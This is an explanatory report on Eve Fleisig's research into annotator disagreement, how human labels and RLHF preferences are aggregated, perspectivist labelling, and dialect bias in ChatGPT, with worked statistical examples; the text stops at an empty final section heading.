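# Eve Fleisig on annotator disagreement and whose preferences human feedback represents

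## Who Eve Fleisig is, and how many people's judgments become one

Eve Fleisig is a computer scientist who works on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on the people whose judgments go into making them. Companies and researchers ask many people to label texts or choose between a model's answers, then merge their judgments into a single label, score or ranking. Fleisig studies what is lost in the merging and whose views the result reflects when people disagree.

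### Princeton, Berkeley and a first study of bias

According to a CV she posted during her doctorate, Fleisig studied computer science with a minor in linguistics at Princeton University from 2018 to 2021, then went to UC Berkeley in 2021. Her undergraduate adviser was the linguist Christiane Fellbaum. The CV lists Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein as her Berkeley advisers, while later biographies list only Klein, who also chaired her dissertation committee. As an intern at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2022, she led the work on FairPrism, a dataset for measuring harms in machine-written text. MilaNLP (2025), a language-technology group at Bocconi University in Milan, welcomed her as a visiting student in October 2025. Her dissertation, *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (2026), followed in May. She has since returned to Princeton, where the Center for Information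 Technology Policy (CITP) lists her as a postdoctoral research associate for 2026–27.

Her undergraduate research with Fellbaum dealt with gender in machine translation. The English word "nurse" has no gender, but a French translator has to choose *infirmier* or *infirmière*. Translation systems tended to choose by stereotype, making nurses women and mechanics men. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) trained a second network, the adversary, to guess gender from the translation model's internal encoding of each sentence. The translation model had to translate well while making gender as hard as possible to guess. At each training step, they computed the change that would most reduce translation error, removed the part in the direction that would most improve the adversary's guesses, and added a push that made those guesses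 worse. They applied this to T5, an existing language model, using 100,000 sentence pairs for each language, and tested it on WinoMT, a set of English sentences with equal numbers of men and women in stereotypical and counter-stereotypical jobs. They measured the gap in F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both misses and false hits) between sentences about men and sentences about women. In the version that reduced this gap most, it fell from 18.8 points to 2.7 in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German. These are reductions of 86% and 91%, though the paper's abstract assigns them to the wrong languages. Overall translation quality fell slightly in French and rose in German. However, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles in German grew from 1.5 points to 7.3.

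Each WinoMT sentence comes with an answer key. If the sentence refers to a developer as "she," a translation that makes the developer a man is wrong, whoever reads it. Most of the work that this report covers concerns questions such as whether a joke about immigrants is offensive, where the only available key is what people say when asked.

### Five ratings, one label

Suppose a company wants a program that flags offensive comments. The program has to learn from examples, so the company pays people, called annotators, to rate comments, say from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very offensive). The judgment recorded for a comment is its label. Several annotators usually rate the same comment, since any one of them may be tired, careless or confused by the instructions. The company then combines their ratings into one, a step called aggregation. It can take a majority vote or an average, or fit a statistical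 model that, for instance, gives more weight to annotators who usually agree with the rest. The company treats the combined label as the "ground truth". It trains the program to reproduce that label and, in testing, counts any departure from it as an error.

In an invented example, five people rate how offensive a comment is, giving it 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4. The last two belong to the group the comment is about, its target group. The mean rating is 1.6. If a rating of 2 or more counts as offensive, the vote is three to two for "not offensive", and the comment stays up.

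The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 2.64, which is large for a five-point scale. About 91% of it comes from the gap between the three outsiders, who average 0.33, and the two members of the target group, who average 3.5. Within each group people nearly agree. A dataset that stores only "1.6" or only "not offensive" doesn't record this split. Five people who rated a comment 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 would also produce a mean of 1.6, but with a variance of 0.24 and little disagreement. Under the same cut-off, they would vote three to two that the comment was "offensive". So the two most common ways of merging labels can disagree about whether one comment is worse than another, even before considering who the raters were.

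The result depends heavily on who the annotators are. If one of the people who answered 0 were replaced by another member of the target group who answered 3, the mean would rise to 2.2 and the vote would flip. How likely that is depends on the company's pool of annotators. If the target group makes up a tenth of the pool and the company picks five people at random for each comment, 59% of panels will have no member of the group, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from it. This means the group could be unanimous about every comment and still lose nearly every vote.

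For tasks with a clear right answer, Fleisig calls it an effective strategy to have several people label each example and average the results, because when nearly everyone agrees, the person who disagrees was probably not paying attention. If the question had been whether the comment contains a phone number, a three-to-two split would mean that somebody had misread it. She objects to averaging for tasks such as detecting hate speech, where a split may reflect a real difference of opinion between groups, and where the people best placed to judge may be a small part of the pool. She has pursued this objection in experiments, with a 2023 model that predicts each annotator's rating separately, and has argued for it as part of an approach called perspectivism, which keeps differences between labels as information.

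Determining whether a given split reflects carelessness or conviction requires more evidence than the five ratings. The two high ratings in the example could come from people who know the slur, or from people who clicked at random and happened to belong to the group. The average is the same in both cases.

### From choices to a reward score

Combining labels on a fixed list of comments is an older and simpler form of aggregation than the one used to train chatbots. Chatbot developers want answers that people find helpful, clear and inoffensive, but nobody can write a formula for that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead ask people to compare answers, then train the model towards the kind they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated through 2026, describes the standard method.

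The process starts with a language model that has already learned from examples to answer questions rather than just continue a text. Annotators see a prompt with two answers from the model and choose the better one. Some interfaces also let them mark how much better it is. An early one at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. As Lambert notes, the developers still reduced each rating to which answer was preferred before training on it, so slight and strong preferences were treated the same.

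From thousands of such choices the developers fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output replaced by a single number, the reward, which is meant to measure how good an answer is. The link between choices and numbers is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

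Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), so the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, and adding 10 to every score changes nothing. With a gap of zero, the two answers are equally likely to win. The predicted chance that people choose a is about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by raising the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the model had ranked them in the wrong order.

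In the last step, the language model produces new answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. Developers also limit how far the language model may move from its starting point, because the reward only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to maximize it picks up its flaws.

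This process aggregates people's judgments, which is easy to miss because nobody counts votes. When the five raters compare two replies, three might prefer a while the two members of the target group prefer b. If that were all the data on the pair, the best-fitting score gap would be the natural logarithm of 3/2, about 0.41, because that gap makes the predicted share for a exactly 60%. The fit would be the same if all five people were nearly indifferent and each had a 60% chance of choosing a. Bradley-Terry assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that choices reflect it with some noise, so it can only treat a standing disagreement between groups as noise. The language model, which trains on the scores, will learn to lean towards a for everyone.

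Real data are patchier than this. Jessica Dai and Fleisig, then fellow students at Berkeley, wrote a short paper, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), that draws on social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. They point out that each annotator sees only a small part of the possible prompts and answers, each answer reaches only a few annotators, and the annotators may not represent the wider population. The reward model then has to score answers that no annotator has seen. Two people who never judged the same text can therefore influence the same score in opposite directions, with no record of a split vote to inspect.

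Outsiders can check very little of this for the most widely used models. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. Developers have also begun to replace some human judgments with judgments from AI models, which cost less than a cent each, while a single human comparison costs a dollar or more. Academic studies have found AI judgments about as good for training, but leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. People outside those companies don't know how much of each kind the latest models use.

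Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. That would be a reason to keep people involved, but it depends on what counts as noise. In the five-rater case, most of what a statistician would call noise came from two raters who agreed with each other. Lambert's own list of open questions in the field includes whether developers should treat annotator disagreement as noise or signal, and how many people it takes to represent a population.

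### Prediction and aggregation

In the introduction to her dissertation, Fleisig writes that language models, including those behind comment filters and chatbots, combine prediction with aggregation. Prediction, the part people notice, means using large amounts of text to estimate an outcome, such as the next word of a sentence or the right label for a comment. Aggregation merges many contributions into that one outcome. A single response draws on many documents, feedback from many users shapes a single model, and the judgments of many crowdworkers go into a filter that passes or blocks a text.

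She acknowledges that aggregation is useful. It reduces a messy world to averaged opinions, and without it nobody could build one model on the work of so many people. But she also sees drawbacks, which she explores through questions that developers seldom have to answer: who gets credit or pay when many people's work goes into a model, how users can steer a system that a single corporation controls, and what is lost when people disagree and the model can give only one response. Debates about what language models can do are mostly about prediction. Aggregation, in her words, "tends to go unspoken", though she regards it as the simplifying assumption that makes accurate prediction possible.

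## Experiments that ask the people concerned

A company can ask members of a group how they would rate a comment that targets them, but it can't do this for every comment on a large platform. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to predict those answers instead. Their system estimates how each annotator would rate a text, predicts which group the text is about, and combines the two to estimate how that group's members would rate it.

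### Predicting each annotator's rating

The ratings came from a dataset of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan that Deepak Kumar and colleagues released in 2021. Five annotators rated each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4, and each annotator rated about 20 comments. Annotators also gave their race, gender, education, political stance and other demographic details. A short survey asked what kinds of site they used, whether they had seen toxic content or been its target, and whether they thought it was a problem.

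Fleisig and her colleagues wrote each annotator's answers as ordinary sentences (the reader is a white woman aged 55 to 64, has a bachelor's degree, and has seen toxic comments) and put them before the comment. They then trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, to predict that annotator's rating. They used sentences instead of coded categories because a language model has already learned associations with such descriptions. A comment with five ratings gave five training examples. The baseline, a model given only the text, learned the average rating.

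The table gives the mean absolute error of several versions, meaning the average size of the gap between the predicted and the actual value.

| What the model saw | One annotator's rating | Average rating of a text | Variance among its annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Text and annotator ID | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
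| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

With everything except the ID, a typical prediction was about two-thirds of a point off, 22% better than the baseline. The error on variance fell by a third, which matters because moderators can use high variance to see that people are split. That error was still large, given that the badly divided five-rater example had a variance of 2.64. The better prediction of average ratings is not very impressive, since the full model had information about who rated each text and the baseline didn't. Fleisig and colleagues call that gain unsurprising.

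The second module predicts the target group. The team trained GPT-2, another existing language model, on Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts that annotators had labeled with the groups each post demeaned or stereotyped. There are too many possible groups for a fixed list, so the module writes its answer as free text. The system converts variants such as "Latinx folks" to one standard term and looks for that term in the annotators' descriptions of themselves.

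The team tested the whole system on texts that at least one member of the predicted group had rated. The error on the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59, and the error on its members' individual ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73. On texts the group found at least slightly offensive, which a moderator would least want to miss, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80.

Fleisig and her co-authors suggest using the system to flag texts on which the target group probably disagrees with the majority, and sending those texts to human moderators. Their tests measured the size of the system's errors but not how often such a flag would be right. The average error was 0.59, so a predicted gap of half a point between the group and everyone else is weak evidence of a real gap.

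The system can also misidentify the group a comment targets. Kumar's data don't record whom a comment targets, so the researchers labelled 100 test comments by hand. The system's predicted groups matched these labels exactly for 58% of the comments and at least partly for 81%. The groups it missed were most often racial. The rating module's accuracy was also uneven, with an average error of 0.37 for politically conservative annotators and 1.24 for liberal ones.

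The team also looked for the least information they could ask of annotators. No single feature clearly improved on the text-only error of 0.88. The error was 0.87 when the model was also given whether annotators thought toxic posts were a problem, 0.88 with race, and 1.0 with gender, education or political leaning. It's odd that one extra fact should make predictions so much worse, and the paper gives a single figure for each version with no range, so small differences may mean little. Combining race, social media use and the view on toxic posts lowered the error to 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographics. A company could therefore ask fewer intrusive questions, but one of the three features is an opinion about toxic posts, which is close to what the model predicts.

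Jury Learning, a rival system that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, did better on the same data, with an error of 0.61. It used demographics and an ID for each annotator, which let it learn individual habits. With demographics alone, its error was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for Fleisig's model with the same features. Fleisig's team suspected that their model, which was built to read text, could make little use of the IDs because they were arbitrary numbers.

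Predicting a group's opinion risks treating the group as if all its members agreed, so they recommend using the model to find the texts that most need a community's own judgment. They don't present any of this as a way to avoid recruiting people.

### How much demographics add

In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, including Fleisig, returned to Kumar's data to separate the sources of information. They gave their models each annotator's demographics and survey answers, along with other comments that person had rated. They prompted two language models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, to predict ratings, and trained small networks on numerical summaries of the text produced by two OpenAI models.

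For three of the four models, demographics added almost nothing once the model had the survey answers and the history. Mistral's error went from 0.70 to 0.69, GPT-3.5's from 0.73 to 0.72, and the smaller OpenAI model's from 0.67 to 0.66. The larger OpenAI model's error fell from 0.69 to 0.61, which equalled Jury Learning. However, that model had already reached 0.66 with history alone, and adding the survey raised its error to 0.69. Its error also fell from 0.69 to 0.66 when the researchers added demographics that another model had guessed from the survey and history. Those guesses contain no new facts about the annotator, so part of the change must come from how the model handles its input. Jaggi and colleagues conclude that demographics may offer little beyond what survey answers provide. Their evidence for this is good for three models but unclear for the larger OpenAI model, which performed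 best.

They also found that leaving out demographic questions doesn't fully protect annotators' privacy. Survey answers alone were enough to guess an annotator's gender correctly 63% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common gender. Asking demographic questions can also be unreliable, since Mechanical Turk workers surveyed by Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) reported frequently lying in response.

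Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, had found no benefit from using demographics on a sample of the same data. Their model had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators. They added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation, but these worked no better than layers shared by randomly drawn groups.

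The ecological fallacy in the title means inferring a person's behaviour from their group's average. A real difference between groups can be of little use for prediction, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one group's ratings average 2.5 and everyone else's average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3 inside each. If the two are equally large, knowing a person's group accounts for only 13% of the variance in ratings. If the first group makes up a tenth of the annotators, that drops to 5%, even though its members still rate a point higher on average. A minority's distinct view can therefore have little effect on a score over all annotators, which is a good reason to report errors for the target group separately, as Fleisig's team did.

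The two 2023 papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Orlikowski and colleagues tested gender, age, education and LGBT status, which didn't help on their own in Fleisig's experiment either. They didn't test race, her most informative demographic feature. Their baseline had already learned each annotator's habits from that person's other ratings, which left less for demographics to explain.

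In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of whether demographics help a model predict people's ratings, by including people the model had never seen. They used five datasets with 2,614 annotators in all, who rated offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with each annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an ID, with both, or with neither. For annotators who had also appeared in training, demographics helped somewhat and IDs helped much more, while adding demographics to the ID made no real difference. The gain from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes nobody else in the test shared, so that the description identified them individually, as an ID would. For new annotators, nothing beat the text alone by a meaningful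 margin.

This could explain some of Fleisig's 2023 result. Her team split the data by text, so most of the annotators in the test set would also have been in the training data, and fewer than 9% of the combinations of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one person. But adding explicit annotator IDs made her model worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it gained mostly by recognising individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues note the conflict and leave it to later work on datasets and model designs. Testing her model on entirely new annotators would help show how much it relies on recognising individuals.

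Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, defend the use of demographics, arguing that earlier studies failed because they used one attribute at a time or had too few ratings per person. On Kumar's toxicity data, they combined eight attributes, including income and religion, and trained their model to give similar representations to annotators who agree. It reached an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. But they also split the data by text, so the same annotators could appear in both training and test sets. From the counts they give, about two-thirds of the test annotators in the toxicity data had appeared in training, as had all but one in their second dataset, of hate speech, so the results don't rule out the name-tag explanation.

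Other recent work groups annotators by how they rate instead of who they are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster, which predicted labels better than majority voting or a separate model per annotator. Inconsistent answers limit what any method can do. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent around 25% of the time. They also conclude that demographic effects depend on the task, and are clearer for hate speech and toxicity than for tasks like judging whether two words are similar.

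A company can therefore use demographics to decide whom to recruit and which groups to compare, but they are a poor basis for predicting what any one person will say.

### FairPrism: three judgments of each machine-written text

Kumar's annotators judged comments written by people. In *FairPrism*, Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure harm in text written by language models. Some of this harm is visible only when the model's reply is read together with the user's message. In one example, a user wonders why people say women should stay in the kitchen, and the model replies with reasons why they should, turning a criticism of a stereotype into support for it.

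FairPrism has 5,000 such pairs of human input and machine output, all related to gender or sexuality. In half of them the program replies, as a chatbot would, and in the other half it continues the user's text, as a writing aid would. The outputs come from models of the time such as GPT-3. Annotators rated the input and the output separately for stereotyping and for demeaning content, on a scale of "not at all", "somewhat" and "very". They named the group affected and marked whether the output agreed with, opposed or ignored any harm in the input. They also said whether seeing the text would put them off using the system for particular purposes. In 1,394 of the 15,000 sets of answers, the annotator objected to an output in a tool for writing emails but not in one for creative writing, and in 750 the reverse was true.

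Three people judged each example in FairPrism, and the dataset keeps all three sets of answers so that a program can be trained to predict where people disagree. The team recruited 206 annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, choosing them to roughly resemble the US population. Of these, 36% identified as LGBTQ+ and 43% had faced discrimination because of their gender. But the researchers deleted the link between each worker and their demographic answers, so a user of the dataset can see a two-to-one split over a joke about gay men but can't tell whether the dissenter was gay. The researchers also admitted only workers who said that gender is different from sex assigned at birth, as a check that they could recognise transphobic content. This means the disagreement in FairPrism is among people already selected for that opinion.

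In a trial run, the team compared three hate-speech filters with almost identical overall F1 scores, between 0.58 and 0.60. On texts that stereotyped without demeaning anyone, one filter was right 64% of the time and the others 25% and 22%. To score the filters, Fleisig and colleagues still had to merge the three judgments into one. They counted a text as harmful if any annotator had marked it so, whereas a majority vote would have overruled a lone objector. They note that users can instead require two of the three annotators to mark a text as harmful.

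### Native speakers judge ChatGPT

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether a chatbot treats people differently because of how they write. They collected real informal messages from letters, social media posts and texts in ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They then sent the messages to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and studied the replies.

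First they checked whether GPT-3.5 answered people in their own variety of English. For each variety they listed ten distinctive features, such as leaving out "is" in Singaporean English, and counted them in about 50 messages and the replies. For Standard American English, the replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages. The figure was 72% for Standard British, but only 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and 2% to 4% for the other varieties. The features that remained were mostly single words that the model repeated from the message.

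At least 11 native speakers of each variety then rated replies to messages in that variety on five-point scales. GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties scored 19% worse than its replies to the two standard ones for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 9% worse for comprehension and 15% worse for condescension. These percentages compare average ratings, not numbers of bad replies. They also depend on how the scale is numbered, so the direction of the difference is more meaningful than the exact percentage. For example, if replies to standard English averaged 2.0 for demeaning content on a scale from 1 to 5, a 25% gap would put the others at 2.5. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would average 1.0 and 1.5, a gap of 50%.

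The comparison is also difficult because Jamaicans rated the replies to Jamaican messages and Americans rated the replies to American ones. A gap could therefore come partly from how each group uses the scale. The messages differed as well, with private letters for some varieties and Reddit posts for others. Most of the raters lived in Europe or North America, whatever variety they spoke. Still, raters found the replies to varieties other than Standard American English about 10% more respectful on average, and the replies to African American English no more stereotyping than those to the standard varieties, so they weren't harsher on every measure.

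When GPT-3.5 was asked to match the writer's style, its replies became 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse on comprehension across all ten varieties. GPT-4, which the researchers tested only with this instruction, understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 given the same instruction, but its replies were 18% more stereotyping. The increase was 39% for the standard varieties and 14% for the others, so the gap between them narrowed because replies to standard English got worse. One Singaporean rater called an exaggerated imitation of Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", while a Jamaican rater was impressed that ChatGPT had understood so much.

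OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so these figures describe ChatGPT in its first years. Later studies have found dialect bias in newer models, though by different methods. For *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), researchers took questions that models had answered correctly in Standard American English and reworded them in other dialects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy on these questions fell by 5 to 11 percentage points in Chicano English and by 6 to 13 in Appalachian English. Any rewording would cause some drop, because the models had answered all of these questions correctly to begin with.

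The problem also appears in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Telling a model that someone speaks a dialect had a stronger effect than showing it text in the dialect.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) ran the most recent test for English in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*. They gave ten models with downloadable weights the same 260 statements in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how probable each model found words such as "reliable" or "lazy" as a description of the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative words were on average more probable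 for African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, by about 20% for Pidgin-speaking tenants, and less probable for Nigerian Standard English. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those from swapping "likes red" for "likes blue". For Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

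Abdullah and Orji measured associations inside the models, which may never appear in a reply. Nobody appears to have repeated Fleisig's experiment, in which native speakers judged replies to text in their own variety, on the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

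## The argument for keeping disagreement in the data

### What voting does well

Suppose five people check whether photographs contain a bird. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right 94% of the time, because at least three people have to be wrong about the same photograph for the vote to be wrong. This works without anyone having to identify who was careless. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank argues against discarding disagreement, but she accepts a single label for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a photograph contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is.

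Statistical models can do better than a plain vote. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each text i has one true label z, which nobody observes, and that each annotator j has a personal pattern of errors, a_j. As Xu and Jurgens set out, the model looks for the error patterns that maximize

Σ_i log Σ_z p(z) Π_j p(y_ij | z, a_j)

where y_ij is the label that annotator j gave text i. For each possible true label, the model works out how likely the annotators' actual answers would be, given their habits. It adds these up, weighting each label by how common it is, and adjusts the habits until the whole dataset is as probable as possible. Even an annotator who regularly mixes up two categories can then be useful.

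Giving everyone one vote is also easy to defend, because it needs no theory about who knows best and stops researchers from favouring the annotators they agree with. Many systems, such as filters that either show or hide a comment, have to give a single output anyway. Keeping annotators' labels separate takes richer data and more computing, and Xu and Jurgens warn that the resulting models may learn the noise of one dataset.

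But voting only helps if people are right more often than wrong. If each of the five annotators has a 40% chance of recognising a coded slur, the majority will catch it 32% of the time, less often than one person alone. With 101, the figure falls to about 2%. Dawid and Skene's model could easily make the same mistake, because it infers the truth largely from what annotators agree on, and would tend to give low reliability ratings to the few who recognised the slur.

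### The case against the average

Fleisig set out her objections in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a position paper with Klein, Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research and Zeerak Talat, who studies hate speech. She and her co-authors grant that voting has a democratic history going back thousands of years, but argue that it works badly when people differ in what they know and in how much the outcome affects them.

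Fleisig and her co-authors begin with two meanings of "bias". In statistics, an annotator is biased if their ratings tend to miss the true value in one direction. In ordinary speech, bias means prejudice. If researchers treat the mean rating as the true value, anyone far from the mean looks biased. In the earlier five-rater example, the person furthest from the mean is the member of the target group who answered 4. That person may know more about the comment than the other raters, in which case the mean reflects any prejudice and their rating does not. The paper cites research by Kapania and colleagues, who found that machine-learning practitioners couldn't tell minority opinions from noise.

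The next step in the argument is to treat lived experience as a kind of expertise. Researchers readily accept a medical degree or fluency in a language as a qualification, but they rarely recruit annotators for their lived experience. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a study by Patton and colleagues in which people from Chicago with community ties labelled texts very differently from graduate students of social work, who were trained in the task but lacked that experience. The difference alone doesn't prove the residents right, but *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a systematic review, cites stronger evidence from Wallace and colleagues, who found that people with direct experience were more accurate than paid crowdworkers on specialised tasks. However, measuring accuracy requires an answer to check against, and there is no independent answer to how offensive a joke is.

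Annotators also disagree on tasks that researchers think of as objective. One is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement on this task persists as researchers collect more ratings, and that noise alone can't explain it. Annotators even differ over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. In another study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited, apparently because they considered what would happen to the wearer.

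These cases have different causes, and clearer instructions would settle the one about birds. They are good evidence that researchers should investigate disagreement before averaging it away, but weaker evidence that they should always preserve it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, build on Fleisig's paper and give a stronger example, in which a majority vote would discard the right answer. An evaluator testing an AI system spots a privacy risk that the others miss, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the system's output.

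Recruiting a more diverse pool of annotators does little good if a majority vote then discards minority labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk in the United States are disproportionately white and young, and a few prolific annotators can supply much of a dataset. Even if a company tripled a target group's share of its pool, from 10% to 30%, the group would have a majority on only 16% of randomly chosen five-person panels. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which merged labels disproportionately matched those of white annotators.

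### Criticisms of perspectivist work

Fleisig and her co-authors also criticize perspectivist research, though they support the approach. Most perspectivist papers, as Plank had pointed out, still test their models against majority labels, so a model is penalized for correctly predicting a minority view. Fleisig and her co-authors attribute this practice to the lack of any other way to score a single output. They suggest comparing the predicted spread of ratings with the actual spread, or scoring predictions for each annotator, as Fleisig did in 2023.

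Researchers also tend not to say how much disagreement they will accept. Annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limit is clear in that case, but people don't agree on what "toxicity" means. If researchers don't state the limit, it defaults to the annotators' average, and people who think it unfair have no stated rule to challenge.

Both problems stem from a reluctance to take a normative stance, that is, to say what a system ought to do and whose judgment should decide. Xu and Jurgens found in 2026 that most fairness evaluations still report gaps between groups without saying which outcome would be fair. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the line between tasks with and without a single truth remains poorly defined, and perspectivist studies mostly reduce disagreement to one social dimension, such as race.

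### From "democratic" to "expert-driven"

Fleisig and colleagues propose that researchers choose openly from a range of approaches, from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. It would be unreasonable to use people with no medical training for a task that requires medical knowledge. When a community sets its own norms, every member's view matters. Between these cases, researchers can recruit extra annotators from groups that would otherwise be underrepresented, or send each text to annotators who know its subject. Researchers who use a majority vote would have to justify it like any other choice.

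Fleisig and her co-authors think that having a chatbot give each user the answer that user prefers only replaces the question of whose preferences to follow with the question of when to personalize. Adapting a scientific explanation to a student's level is useful, but adapting an answer to a user's false beliefs spreads misinformation. In content moderation, personalization also misses part of the harm, because a personal filter can hide a slur from the people it targets while everyone else still sees it.

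Some disagreements disappear once a better answer is available. If one rater prefers a reply because it is non-discriminatory and another prefers a different reply because it is concise, a reply with both qualities could satisfy them. A chatbot can write that reply, but a filter can only show or hide what already exists. Developers also have to know why each rater chose as they did, which a choice between two replies doesn't record. This approach fails when the raters' values conflict, for example when one person enjoys a joke for the stereotype that offends another.

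### Whose view counts, and what if the group is divided?

Once researchers accept that some annotators know better, they have to decide which ones. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that taking offence is subjective but that racism and sexism are not. A statement such as "women need to be protected" expresses a stereotype that a culture shares, whether or not a particular reader minds it. If researchers treat every annotator's view as equally valid, they let people vote on whether the stereotype is there. Cercas Curry and her co-authors recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting annotators with relevant experience, and letting other annotators say when they lack it.

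This fits the call in Fleisig's paper for explicit limits, but it doesn't settle who should set them. The critics point out that many people in a culture may take a stereotype for a compliment. Cercas Curry and colleagues also concede that it is probably impossible to recruit annotators who can recognise every instance, or even to know what experience those annotators would need.

Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against treating group membership as what qualifies an annotator. They draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy in which a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people acquire by reflecting together on their oppression and resisting it. Members of an oppressed group are more likely to acquire a standpoint, but not all do, and outsiders can too. Recruiting more members may therefore add little insight while creating a lot of false confidence. They also say that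 not every minority position is worth preserving. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups, and asking annotators for their reasons as well as their ratings.

The philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, gives a reason to be wary of relying on leaders. He accepts that people's social position affects what they know, but objects to habitually deferring to whoever represents a group in an influential room, because those people often got there through advantages that most of their group lack. A journalist once offered him a story because he is Black and she isn't, though he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. Community leaders and advocates are an obvious case of the people he describes, though his essay isn't about labelling data. He prefers arrangements like the one in Flint, Michigan, where residents who noticed foul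 tap water worked with scientists to prove that it contained lead, although no laboratory can test whether a comment is offensive.

Members of a group may also disagree with each other. If the two members of the target group in the five-rater example had answered 0 and 4, their average of 2 would describe neither of them. Fleisig's 2023 system predicts an average for the group, which could hide such a split, although its predictions for individual annotators might reveal it. The 2024 paper recommends publishing individual labels where possible and stating the decision rule so that people can contest it. These steps keep the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide which rating to follow.

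Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, makes a broader objection, mainly to the perspectivist movement and its manifesto rather than to Fleisig. He says that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth, since an annotator can report a reaction honestly and still be wrong about the text. Fleisig and her co-authors don't answer him directly, but their expert-driven option partly addresses this objection because it doesn't give every sincere view equal weight. Valette also complains that perspectivists leave annotation tedious and badly paid, and that arduous work can cause variation in labels. This is harder to answer because a tired annotator and one with a firm view can give the same rating.

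### Telling dissent from carelessness

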